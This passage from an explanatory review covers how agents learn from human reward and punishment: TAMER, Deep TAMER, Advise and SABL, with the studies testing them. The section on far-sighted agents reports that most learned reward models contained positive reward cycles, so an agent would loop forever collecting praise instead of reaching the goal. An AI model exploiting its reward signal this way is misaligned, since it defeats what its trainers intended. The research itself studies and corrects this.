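In Coroiu and colleagues' workshop, people who chose when to rate the robots gave barely more than half as many ratings as people who were prompted, but could have conveyed more information. Their ratings were 78% positive, which allows up to 0.76 bits each, while prompted ratings were 93% positive and so could carry less. Multiplying by the number of ratings gives a ceiling of about 4.0 bits per session for the self-started group and 3.4 for the prompted group. Self-started ratings were also a much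 closer match to how safe people later said they had felt in questionnaires. However, the prompt appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged positive ratings. The robots also stopped automatically to avoid collisions, so in a literal sense the distance was always "sufficient".

Praise also becomes more common because the agent improves, and each press then carries less information. If the trainer is wrong 20% of the time, and the agent knows how often it is right but not on which steps, a press carries the full 0.28 bits when the agent is right half the time, about 0.1 bits when it is right 90% of the time, and about 0.01 bits when it is right 99% of the time. At these higher accuracies, most presses confirm what the agent already expected, and a punishment is more likely to reflect the trainer's mistake than the agent's, so the last few errors are the slowest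 to remove.

Trainers also miss things. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this for comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two options. The probability of picking the first option is

σ(η + βΔ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here Δ is how much better the first option really is, β is how much attention the person pays to the difference, and η is the person's habit of favouring one answer regardless of the options. A near-even split of answers can mean the options are about equally good (Δ is small) or the difference is large but hard to see (β is small). No number of answers is enough on its own to tell which is true.

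When attention (β) is low, the information in each answer falls with the square of β. If two options differ by one unit and the trainer has no habitual bias, then by Xing's bound, telling which is better with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 answers at β = 1, 14 at β = 0.5 and 325 at β = 0.1. A tired trainer who is half as attentive therefore needs to give about four times as many answers. The formula could also describe a good-or-bad press if Δ measured how far an action lies above or below the trainer's standard, though Xing doesn't test this.

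Xing's evidence from real people is indirect. If attention varies from one comparison to another, preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which no single scale of quality would produce. In 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models, this circular part made up 4.2% of the pattern, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. But Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from different people about different questions can also create circular preferences.

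### How much the behaviour requires

The bit calculation gives a lower bound, and an agent may not be able to get near it with good-or-bad signals, because "wrong" carries little information when there are many alternatives. Suppose an agent with a list of 100 tasks performs whole tasks one by one until the trainer approves. Each "wrong" rules out only one task, so the agent needs about 50 attempts on average, even with a perfect trainer. If the trainer can instead judge a step that half the remaining tasks share, each verdict halves the list, and seven verdicts are enough. The two-minute figure above assumes steps like that.

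*PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how many cases a learner needs when it finds out only whether its answers are right. The cases are drawn at random, and the learner gives one answer to each. The paper proves that the number of cases needed to get the error rate down to ε is proportional to B/ε, up to logarithmic factors. B is the number of alternatives the learner has to rule out, added up over all the situations in which they can vary.

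The lower bound comes from a case where the learner knows the right move everywhere except on one square, where any of four moves could be right. Each visit to the square tests one move, so after c visits and a final guess the learner can succeed in at most c + 1 of the four cases. Such squares can also be rare. A learner that has to be right 99% of the time must handle situations that come up once in a hundred steps, and the wait for them is why the bound includes a division by ε.

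For the lookup table, B is 300, because each of the 100 squares has three wrong moves. For a list of 100 tasks with four possible moves per step, B is at most 9, because the list can include every combination of moves on at most three squares. Three squares require 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tasks, and a fourth would require 256. Prior knowledge thus reduces B at least 33-fold, close to the 30-fold saving in the bit calculation. The theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it doesn't give the teaching time in minutes.

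Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, extended this to learners that may ask whether the right answer belongs to some group of answers. Their example is a drug that works against several species of bacteria. If the patient recovers, one of those species caused the infection. They replace the count of alternatives with a measure of how hard the alternatives are to tell apart using the available questions, which is never larger than the count and can be much smaller. Asking about a large group doesn't always help, because the answer reveals nothing if the group contains every remaining candidate. They also cite an earlier result that telling a learner only whether its guess was right, instead of giving it the right answer, can multiply the number of examples it needs by roughly the number of possible answers. That penalty is modest with four possible moves,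 but it would be severe for a robot arm with thousands of possible movements.

Both theorems assume an idealised trainer who always answers, never makes a mistake and has a fixed behaviour in mind that the agent can represent. Other results allow for mistakes. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) gives bounds for teachers who are more likely to err when two options are close in value, but the bounds are informative only if the teacher is right more than half the time even on the hardest question. In simulations for *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023), easier questions led to a better policy. With the same number of questions, the learned policy's average error was 0.05 when the margin separating right from wrong answers was 0.02, and 0.005 when the margin was 0.1.

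Researchers agree less on whether more feedback always helps. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats human judgement as a channel with limited capacity and argues that adding labels alone can't bring the error below a certain level. The argument uses Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error for anyone choosing among several possibilities with too little information. If there are 100 equally likely tasks and our trainer supplies 3.3 bits in a minute, the minimum error after that minute is about 35%. In Cao's lower bound, everything the person conveys about a target has to fit within one fixed capacity. Xing uses the same inequality but adds up the information from successive answers, so the minimum falls as answers accumulate.

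A trainer's random mistakes average out over enough repetitions. But if the trainer misjudges the same step in the same way every time, more feedback on that step won't correct the error.

### How much the agent gets out of each press

An agent can learn some things without a person, such as that walking into a chair moves the chair, and save the trainer's feedback for what only the trainer knows. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) formalizes this for an agent that first explores by itself and then asks a person to compare pieces of behaviour. The number of comparisons depends on how complicated the person's wishes are, not on how complicated the world is. It also grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons.

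Similarly, in the simulations of active reward learning, the agent took about 2,000 steps in its environment to reach a policy within 0.01 of the best one, but asked its simulated teacher only about 150 questions. When the questions were chosen well, the agent needed about 70 to get within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with 200 when they were not chosen this way. The teacher was a program, so these numbers don't measure how long a person would stay interested.

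The remaining saving comes from generalisation. A Tetris board ten squares wide and twenty high has 2²⁰⁰ patterns of filled and empty squares, far too many for a lookup table. Knox and colleagues' agent described each placement by 46 features of its effect on the board, and learned one weight for each feature. If every weight needed four bits of accuracy, the whole policy would take 184 bits, slightly less than the lookup table for a grid of 100 squares. A single press in response to one placement also changes the agent's predictions for every other placement that shares those features.

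Forty-six weights can't represent a trainer's judgement of every placement exactly, so a press that improves the fit for some placements can also worsen it for others. Knox and colleagues suspect this is one reason deliberate errors hurt their agents. Feedback on terrible placements may have made the agents better at ranking those placements but worse at telling the best from the second best. They also suggest that the trainers may have become frustrated and given worse feedback. To separate the two explanations, they propose training the agents again on the same placements with a fixed rule in place of the human judgements.

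## Can an agent learn by predicting its trainer's judgement?

An agent can treat each press as an example of the trainer's judgement, such as +1 for a particular move in a particular situation. TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") uses these examples to predict how the trainer would judge moves she has never commented on. Knox and Stone gave the algorithm its standard form in 2009.

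### One step of TAMER

The agent goes through the same loop on every step:

1. It describes the current state s and each available action a by a list of numbers f(s, a), the *features*. In Tetris, one feature might be the number of holes that a placement leaves.
2. It predicts the trainer's judgement of each action. In Knox and Stone's version the prediction is a weighted sum of the features, Ĥ(s, a) = w · f(s, a), with one weight in w for each feature.
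3. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
4. It adds up the trainer's presses since the last step, counting +1 for a reward and −1 for a punishment. The total is h.
5. If h is not zero, it adjusts the weights to bring its prediction for that action closer to h:

w ← w + α [h − w · f(s, a)] f(s, a)

The step size α sets how far one press moves the weights. A designer can replace the weighted sum with another method of *supervised learning* (learning from examples with known answers), such as a neural network.

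Suppose again that the dog is at the fork, with one feature for each move, all weights at zero and α = 0.2. The dog goes north, and the worker presses red. The prediction for north drops to −0.2. The prediction for east is still 0, so the dog goes east next time. A green press then raises the prediction for east to 0.2. The dog never has to experiment at random, because punishment makes it try something else. Knox and Stone found that this was enough exploration for their tasks, but it fails if the trainer doesn't know about the best action.

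The agent chooses correctly as long as it ranks the actions in the same order as the trainer does, even if its predictions differ in size from the trainer's judgements. With α = 0.01, for example, four rewards in a row raise a prediction from 0 to only about 0.04.

When the trainer is silent, the 2009 algorithm changes nothing, so a TAMER agent keeps its behaviour when the praise stops.

Learning this way assumes that the trainer's judgement is stable. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, and chose an update rule that lets new presses override old ones. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) plotted people's ratings of agents in three video games and found that similar stretches of behaviour often got very different ratings. They attribute this to changing expectations, but the plots don't show when people gave each rating, so ordinary inconsistency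 could also explain the differences.

### Sharing out a late press

A late press could refer to any of several recent actions, so TAMER divides it among them. The designer first chooses a probability density p(x) for a delay of x seconds. If action i began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, its share of the credit is the probability that the delay lies between those two times:

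cᵢ = ∫ p(x) dx, from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

The shares add up to 1. The agent uses them to average the features of the recent actions, f̄ = Σ cᵢ f(sᵢ, aᵢ), and updates its weights as if the trainer had judged that average:

w ← w + α [h − w · f̄] f̄

Suppose that all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds are equally likely and that the agent acts twice a second. If a press arrives just as an action ends, the agent spreads it over the last eight actions. Seven lie wholly inside the 3.8-second window and get 0.5/3.8, or 13%, each. The latest gets only 8%, because nobody could have reacted to its last 0.2 seconds.

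A punishment for one wrong turn therefore also lowers the predictions for seven other moves. Over many presses the agent can identify the wrong turn, because it is in the window every time the trainer punishes it, while the moves around it vary. But if the agent always makes the same eight moves in the same order, it can hardly tell from the presses which one was wrong. A wide window allows for more of the late presses, but the agent then needs more presses to identify the wrong move.

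Knox and Stone used a much narrower window for Mountain Car, from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, about as long as three of the car's actions. In Tetris, each press applied to the previous piece.

### Why TAMER ignores the future

TAMER sets γ to 0 because Knox and Stone assume that a trainer's judgement already accounts for long-term consequences. Her signal is more like an action value Q(s, a) than a reward for one step. An agent that also added up her predicted future feedback would count the same consequences twice.

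Ignoring the future also makes the algorithm simple. In an online supplement, Knox and Stone explain how to convert Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, into TAMER. The programmer sets γ to 0, makes the agent always take the action it rates best, replaces the environment reward with the trainer's signal, and skips the update when there is no signal. The programmer also removes the mechanism that passes credit back to earlier steps, and usually lowers the step size.

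With γ = 0, a TAMER agent can't learn the loop in the corridor, and Chuang and colleagues found such learners the easiest to teach. But some trainers don't judge actions the way TAMER assumes. State training rewards the dog for being on the path whichever way it is heading, which would teach a TAMER agent that both directions are equally good.

Because the agent ignores the future, the trainer has to guide every step, or "micromanage" it, as Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) put it in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*. A dog that has learned the way to the yellow room with TAMER has a rating for each move along the way, but it has not learned that the room is the goal. If somebody blocks the corridor, the trainer has to teach it a new route. An agent that could plan would only need to learn which square is the goal. On a grid of 100 squares, that takes 6.6 bits, compared with 200 bits to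 learn a separate move for every square.

### Tetris, Mountain Car and a robot

Nine people trained Knox and Stone's Tetris agents, and 19 trained the Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of each group could not program. The Tetris trainers practised for about ten minutes and then trained for about fifteen. They also got some coaching, such as advice to reward the agent heavily when it finally did something they had been waiting for. The researchers offered the best trainer a prize, which was a choice of good vodka or a good dinner.

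Knox and Stone compared the results with published figures for programs that had learned Tetris without a trainer:

| Method | Lines per game by game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games needed for peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

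TAMER learned by far the fastest at the start, but the genetic algorithm ended up clearing almost 9,000 times as many lines. The table is only a rough comparison, because the other figures come from different research groups, whose programs may have used different features to describe the board. But the choice of features alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

In Mountain Car the gap was smaller. Each trainer taught three agents for 20 episodes, and Knox and Stone counted only the last two agents. They compared these with two versions of Sarsa(λ), one tuned to do well over 3 episodes and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, after which the two were about equal. Agents taught by the five best trainers beat both versions, and agents taught by the five worst did somewhat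 worse than the 20-episode version. The comparison is a little unfair to TAMER, because it leaves out the many practice runs used to tune Sarsa(λ). The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen, which is encouraging, though four is a very small sample.

A physical robot adds problems that a simulation doesn't have. Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), used TAMER to teach a wheeled robot called Nexi to respond to an object that the trainer moved around the room. Nexi received only the distance and angle to the object, and could turn left, turn right, go forward or stay still. It predicted the trainer's judgement of an action from her or his judgements in the most similar earlier situations. Knox himself taught it five behaviours with the same algorithm, changing only his feedback and how he moved the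 object:

| Behaviour | Minutes of active training | Minutes in total |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the object | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Stop about two feet from it | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Turn away from it | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Turn from side to side unless it is in front | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Move as if the object repels it from behind | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Total time includes periods when Knox had switched learning off. The first behaviour took longest, but it wasn't necessarily the hardest. By the time Knox taught the other four, he had more practice, a better strategy and an improved system.

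Most of the failed sessions failed because Knox and the robot had different information. When the object moved out of range of the tracking cameras, Nexi kept acting on the object's last known position, while Knox judged the robot's behaviour by the object's actual position. An alarm for lost tracking fixed this. The robot also took time to visibly move after choosing a new action, so feedback could be applied to the wrong action. The researchers made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to give Knox time to see it. The study shows that TAMER can teach a real robot several behaviours in minutes, but it is weak evidence about untrained people because its only trainer was one of the algorithm's inventors.

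### When looking ahead fails, and when it works

Most earlier designers also made their agents short-sighted, though less so than TAMER. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, point out that ordinary reinforcement learning rarely uses a discount factor (γ) below 0.9, whereas Cobot used 0.7 and several other projects used 0.75 or 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its full value.

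To test whether agents need to be short-sighted, Knox and Stone gave the reward models that TAMER had learned from the 19 Mountain Car trainers to a learner that took future reward into account. With γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, with the car never reaching the goal in the time allowed. With γ = 0.99, 18 models performed this badly. As γ rose, the agents collected more predicted reward but did worse at the task. However, the trainers had taught agents with γ = 0, and might have given different feedback to an agent that took future reward into account.

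So the researchers ran a live experiment with workers from Mechanical Turk. A simulated robot had to cross a grid of 30 squares to reach some water, which took at least 19 steps. It learned a reward model with TAMER's method and then planned with it by repeatedly recalculating the value of every square:

V(s) ← max over a of [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the square that action a leads to. The program, VI-TAMER, went through the whole grid about 40 times per step, so it could plan almost perfectly for the rewards it predicted. Any failure therefore had to come from the goal of maximizing those rewards.

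The analysis covered 42 trainers, each of whom taught an agent with one of five values of γ. Agents did worse as γ rose, and significantly fewer reached the water on all five attempts at γ = 0.9 or γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Of the 42 learned reward models, 35 had at least one positive reward cycle, which an agent with γ = 1 would repeat forever.

At each value of γ, the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than the ones that did. In earlier studies, 45 of the 46 people who trained Tetris or Mountain Car agents gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more reward than punishment.

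But this isn't a fixed trait. In the grid experiment, most people whose agents had γ = 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward. Knox and Stone think some of them adapted to the agent, and one trainer reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Another reason could be that these agents misbehaved more, giving their trainers more to punish. Ho and colleagues, who compared feedback for the same steps, found little sign of adaptation.

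As in the corridor, the trouble comes from the way an episode ends. Suppose a trainer adds a bonus c to every signal. If the agent reaches the goal in n steps and the episode ends there, the bonuses are worth

c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

With c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, this is 8.7 for an agent that takes the shortest route of 19 steps, and 50 for one that never reaches the goal. If the agent returns to the start after reaching the goal and keeps collecting the bonus, every policy gains the same 50, so the bonus doesn't affect which policy is best.

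Knox and Stone repeated the experiment in this *continuing* form and analysed data from 107 trainers. Agents with γ = 0.99 now did as well as those with γ = 0, and no two settings differed significantly.

The researchers then tested what the successful agents had learned besides a route. Of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99, 18 found the water every time when started from ten different squares off the best path. When the researchers blocked the usual path near the end, 9 of the 19 found a way round, as did one agent with γ = 0.9 and one with γ = 1. No agent with γ below 0.9 did. Agents at different settings may have explored different parts of the grid during training, which could explain some of the difference on the unfamiliar squares. Even so, the results suggest that planning can do some of the work that TAMER leaves to the trainer.

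VI-TAMER can recalculate every square because there are only 30. In a bigger task, an agent usually has to focus its planning on situations it can soon reach. When Knox and Stone limited the planning in this way, the median agent first reached the water after 250 steps, compared with 70 for full planning. They explain that the trainer's praise makes squares near the agent look valuable, while distant squares still have their initial value of zero. The agent therefore stays where it is, and the trainer can't comment on squares the agent never visits. Starting with high values everywhere would make the agent explore, but it would then ignore its trainer for a long time, which would frustrate her.

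In the original task, a trainer could avoid the problem by only punishing the agent, which would then hurry to the goal to end the punishment. This fails if the episode can also end badly. A further experiment had a pit closer to the start than the water, so an agent that received only punishment would do best to jump into the pit. The continuing version with full planning again gave the best results. In the version where episodes ended, agents with limited planning succeeded more than those with full planning, perhaps because they were worse at finding the loops.

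Knox and Stone recommend that designers of practical systems keep their agents short-sighted for now. They see more promise in agents that look ahead, but the evidence for them comes from a very small grid.

### Deep TAMER

The original TAMER needed a designer to choose good features. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network so that an agent could learn from the image on a screen. The researchers tested it on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a character, rolls the ball and can make it swerve once on its way to the pins. The agent's input was the two latest screen images, which together contain 51,200 numbers. A trainer couldn't press a button often enough to teach a large network from scratch, so the researchers reduced what the network had to learn from the trainer and reused the trainer's feedback.

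Before anyone began training the agent, the researchers ran the game with random moves and taught part of the network, the *encoder*, to compress each image into 100 numbers from which another network could reconstruct it. This step needed no human feedback. They then froze the encoder, so only a small network with about 2,000 weights had to learn from the trainer.

The agent also stored every press with the recent actions that press might refer to. It learned from each new press immediately, and every ten steps it learned again from a random sample of stored presses. People pressed about once every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the network got about four updates from new feedback and ten from stored feedback. The original TAMER used each press only once.

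Warnell and colleagues changed the handling of delay too. For each action in the window, Deep TAMER minimizes

cᵢ [Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − h]²

where cᵢ is the probability that the press refers to that action. This pulls every prediction towards h separately, whereas the original compares h with the weighted average of the predictions. Suppose a press of +1 could equally well refer to either of two actions, with predictions of 2 and 0. Their average is already 1, so the original would change nothing, but Deep TAMER would move both predictions towards 1. The researchers thought that this better reflected how people give feedback, but they didn't test it separately.

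Nine people each played two games, practised training for ten minutes and then trained a new Deep TAMER agent for fifteen. A session produced roughly 1,000 signals. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after seven minutes and a professional games tester after fifteen. Six of the nine agents finished with a better score than their trainer. Standard deep reinforcement-learning programs of the time scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270, even after days of training. Another nine people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. Deep TAMER differed from the original in several ways, so the experiment can't show how much the encoder, the stored feedback or the larger network contributed.

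Bowling suited this method because it is easier to recognise a good roll than to make one. But bowling also shows a limit of the assumption behind γ = 0. Trainers tended to wait until the pins had fallen, two to four seconds after the decisive action, so they were judging the outcome of the roll. Deep TAMER could handle this delay because its window reached back four seconds, but at about 20 actions a second, that spread the feedback from each press over 76 actions. In a smaller test, agents did worse with a delay distribution that gave most of the credit to the last second or so. If the outcome had come a minute later, the window would have had to cover more than a thousand actions.

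Deep TAMER was an advance in 2017, but it is now a baseline that newer methods beat. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested an updated version with 50 untrained people. It performed about as well as the paper's own method at bowling but much worse in two games that involved searching a maze. Deep TAMER also learned poorly in experiments for *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) when 30% of the feedback was wrong, but it could learn the task once the researchers added a step to detect and correct likely errors.

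## Can feedback and silence be read as evidence about the right action?

In TAMER, a mistaken press changes the agent's prediction as much as a correct one, and the agent learns nothing from silence. An agent can instead treat the trainer's response as evidence about which action is right, as the sign-reader did. But the sign-reader assumed that trainers make mistakes at a fixed rate, while real trainers differ in how often they are wrong and in when they stay silent.

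### Counting right and wrong

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, gave the idea a simple form in an algorithm called Advise. The trainer labels some of the agent's actions "right" or "wrong", and C is the probability that a label is correct (her *reliability*). For each action in each state, the agent subtracts the number of "wrong" labels from the number of "right" ones to get a surplus, Δ. The probability that the action is right is then

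C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

This is Bayes' rule starting from even odds. Each "right" multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" divides them by the same factor. With C = 0.8 the factor is 4, so the action is 80% likely to be right after one more "right" than "wrong", 94% after two more and 98.5% after three more.

Unreliable trainers are expensive. When the action really is right, each label raises the surplus by 2C − 1 on average, which is 0.6 for C = 0.8 but only 0.1 for C = 0.55. The cost of reaching 95% confidence is therefore:

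| Reliability C | Surplus needed | Labels needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 40 |
| 0.55 | 15 | 150 |

Halving the amount by which the trainer's accuracy exceeds chance roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. These figures also assume that her mistakes are independent. If she taps the button five times for one step, an agent that counts the taps as five separate labels at C = 0.8 will put the odds at 1,024 to 1, when they should probably be 4 to 1.

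The formula above allows several actions to be right in the same state. Griffith and colleagues mostly used a stricter version in which only one is right, so a label on one action also changes the probabilities of the others. The agent gives each action a weight of (C/(1 − C))^Δ and divides it by the total weight to get the action's probability. For a dog with four possible moves and C = 0.8, one "right" for going east raises the probability of east from 25% to 57%. One "wrong" for going north cuts north to 8%, but leaves the other three tied at 31%.

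Advise was designed for tasks that also supply an environment reward. From its own experience, the agent works out the probability π_R that each action is the best one, and multiplies this by the probability π_F from the trainer's labels:

π(s, a) ∝ π_R(s, a) × π_F(s, a)

Suppose the dog's experience at the fork gives north a 0.7 probability of being the better move, and the trainer has labelled east "right" once. The products are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for north and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for east, so the dog goes east with probability 0.24 / (0.14 + 0.24) ≈ 0.63. As the dog gains experience, the probabilities based on that experience move towards 0 and 1, so a few labels matter less.

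A reviewer for NeurIPS, where the paper appeared, objected that Δ turns the labels into values, which the paper says it avoids. That is correct as arithmetic, but C determines how much weight the total gets. The agent also never adds up the labels it expects to receive later, so it has no reason to repeat a loop of actions to collect praise.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. The trainer was a program, so they could set how often it gave labels and how often it was right. With a correct label after every action, Advise achieved 77% of the possible improvement over learning without a trainer in Pac-Man and 45% in Frogger. The best of three methods that converted labels into rewards achieved 58% and 16%. With labels on half the actions and C = 0.8, Advise still did better in Frogger (22% against 9%) but worse in Pac-Man (13% against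 25%).

The competing methods also needed settings for how large a reward each label was worth and how quickly the trainer's influence should fade. With their old settings, they were almost useless on a bigger Frogger board with 33,360 states, while Advise still helped. Advise uses an estimate of the trainer's reliability, which doesn't need retuning for a bigger board because it describes the trainer.

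The agent's estimate of the trainer's reliability does have to be roughly right, though. When the program's true reliability was 0.8 and the agent assumed 0.55, the labels hardly helped. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimates can lead to a bad policy, especially when labels are rare. An agent that assumes 0.8 is 98.5% sure an action is right once it has received three more positive labels than negative ones. If the trainer's reliability is really 0.55, the agent should be only 65% sure.

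### Labels from people

A simulated trainer makes exactly the kind of random mistakes that the formula assumes. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested the method with 26 volunteers. They all watched the same five-minute videos of Pac-Man, who paused after each move so they could press "correct action" or "bad action". The researchers assumed C = 0.7 and gave each person's labels to an agent, which then played 1,000 games. They compared the volunteers with a program that knew one winning policy and labelled any departure from it as bad.

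| Source of the labels | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could have done better" | 459 | 410 |

The volunteers did better than the program because they accepted many ways of winning. This is evidence against assuming that only one action is right, at least for games like Pac-Man. The paper's margins of error are too narrow because they were calculated as if 30 runs with one person's labels were 30 independent samples, but the gap between the volunteers and the program on the second board is large.

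In the study where teachers were silent 30% of the time, Cederborg and colleagues first had everyone label two videos freely. They then split the teachers into two groups of 13 and showed them mirror images of the same videos with new instructions. One group was told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean he had made no mistake, and that they should press "bad" whenever he could have done better and "correct" only when they were sure he had made the best move. The other group was told the reverse. The first instructions made the labels much less useful, and the second made little difference. The first group's scores almost matched the program's, perhaps because the instructions led people to mark acceptable moves as bad, as the program did.

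Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the agent interpreted silence. Counting it as approval improved the scores, even for people who had been told that silence meant "could have done better". The moves in the videos were better than random ones, so an agent gained by approving of them whatever the teacher did. An agent given a "good" label for every move did better than one given a "bad" label for every move. The improvement therefore doesn't show that people are naturally silent when they are content. The researchers acknowledge this and call for tests in other tasks.

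### What silence can mean

If a reward is +1 and a punishment is −1, silence looks like 0. Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014) that an agent can't tell what to do with a 0. It is better than −1, so perhaps the agent should carry on, but worse than +1, so perhaps it should try something else. The answer depends on the trainer. A trainer who gives rewards but never punishes is probably unhappy when she stays silent, while one who only punishes is probably satisfied.

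*Strategy-aware Bayesian learning*, or SABL, builds this into the probabilities. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), describe a trainer by three numbers. She misjudges an action with probability ε. If she thinks the action was right, she withholds the reward with probability μ⁺. If she thinks it was wrong, she withholds the punishment with probability μ⁻. The last two columns below show a trainer who mostly just punishes, with ε = 0.1, μ⁺ = 0.9 and μ⁻ = 0.1:

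| Response | Probability if the action was right | Probability if it was wrong | Example, right | Example, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Silence from this trainer is about 4.6 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one. A reward or punishment shifts the odds by a factor of 9, so three silences slightly outweigh two punishments. If the agent is right half the time, each step gives it 0.43 bits of information when it learns from silence and 0.27 bits when it doesn't.

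The strategy affects only the meaning of silence. A reward multiplies the odds that the action is right by (1 − ε)/ε, whatever the values of μ⁺ and μ⁻. Silence carries no information if the two values are equal. If silence counted in favour of the action, swapping the values makes it count equally strongly against it.

In each situation, a SABL agent starts by giving every action the same probability of being right, and takes the most likely one. It then multiplies each probability by the matching entry in the table and rescales them to add up to 1. If the trainer presses several times for one action, only the last press counts, so she can correct a mistake.

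A second version, I-SABL, also works out the strategy. Once rewards and punishments have made the right action clear in some situations, the agent can check whether this trainer tends to go quiet after right actions or wrong ones. It goes back and forth between estimating the strategy and re-estimating the right actions until the answer stops changing. In each situation it picks the action with the highest value of

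α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

where α and β come from the estimated strategy and from the error rate ε, which the designer has to set in advance. β is positive for a trainer who mostly punishes and negative for one who mostly rewards.

### Dogs, rats and trainers

To test SABL, Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a virtual dog to chase rats out of a field. Many of the volunteers came from online groups for dog trainers. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The dog had no information about which points lay on the same side, so it had to learn the right direction for each point separately.

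The first study compared SABL with two simple reward-based learners, one modelled on TAMER and the other on Cobot. SABL learned all 12 answers in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the others. SABL assumed μ⁺ = μ⁻ and therefore ignored silence, so silence doesn't explain its better results. One difference was that the reward-based learners averaged the feedback for each action, whereas SABL accumulated it as evidence, so a mistaken punishment didn't necessarily outweigh many rewards.

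The second study does show that silence can be useful evidence. I-SABL learned all 12 answers in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, and needed significantly fewer steps. The two performed about equally until 75% of the answers were correct, as expected if I-SABL first has to learn the trainer's habits. However, only 26 people completed any training, and they came mainly from dog-training groups, where many trainers reward and rarely punish.

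How much I-SABL helps other people depends on how they train. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, sorted sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones:

| Strategy | Volunteers' sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced (responds to both) | 93 | 446 |
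| Reward-focused | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive (responds to neither) | 3 | 10 |

Among the Mechanical Turk workers, 86% of sessions were balanced, so silence was rarer and there was less to gain from interpreting it. But the balanced category is broad enough to include trainers whose silence is informative. For example, a trainer who is silent after 5% of the actions she thinks right and 40% of those she thinks wrong counts as balanced. Even if she misjudges 10% of actions, her silence is about four times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one.

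The researchers also replaced the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow, which made no significant difference to people's strategies. When the dog yelped at each punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10–14% without the yelp. This difference wasn't statistically significant either, though it might reflect sympathy for the dog.

### From single answers to whole tasks

SABL can also choose among possible tasks if the designer lists them and supplies a way to work out the best policy for each. A reward for stepping east then counts in favour of every task for which east is the best step. Peng and colleagues gave their virtual dog this version of SABL and built their variable-speed agent on it.

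Loftin and colleagues tested it in simulation on a grid of 225 squares, with 48 possible goals and four rules about which obstacles to avoid, making 192 tasks. The simulated trainers made mistakes 5% of the time. The table gives the average number of steps before the right task became the likeliest:

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL (infers the strategy) | SABL, correct strategy | SABL, balanced strategy assumed | SABL, opposite strategy assumed |
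|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 69 | 65 | 153 | Usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 51 | 191 | Usually failed |

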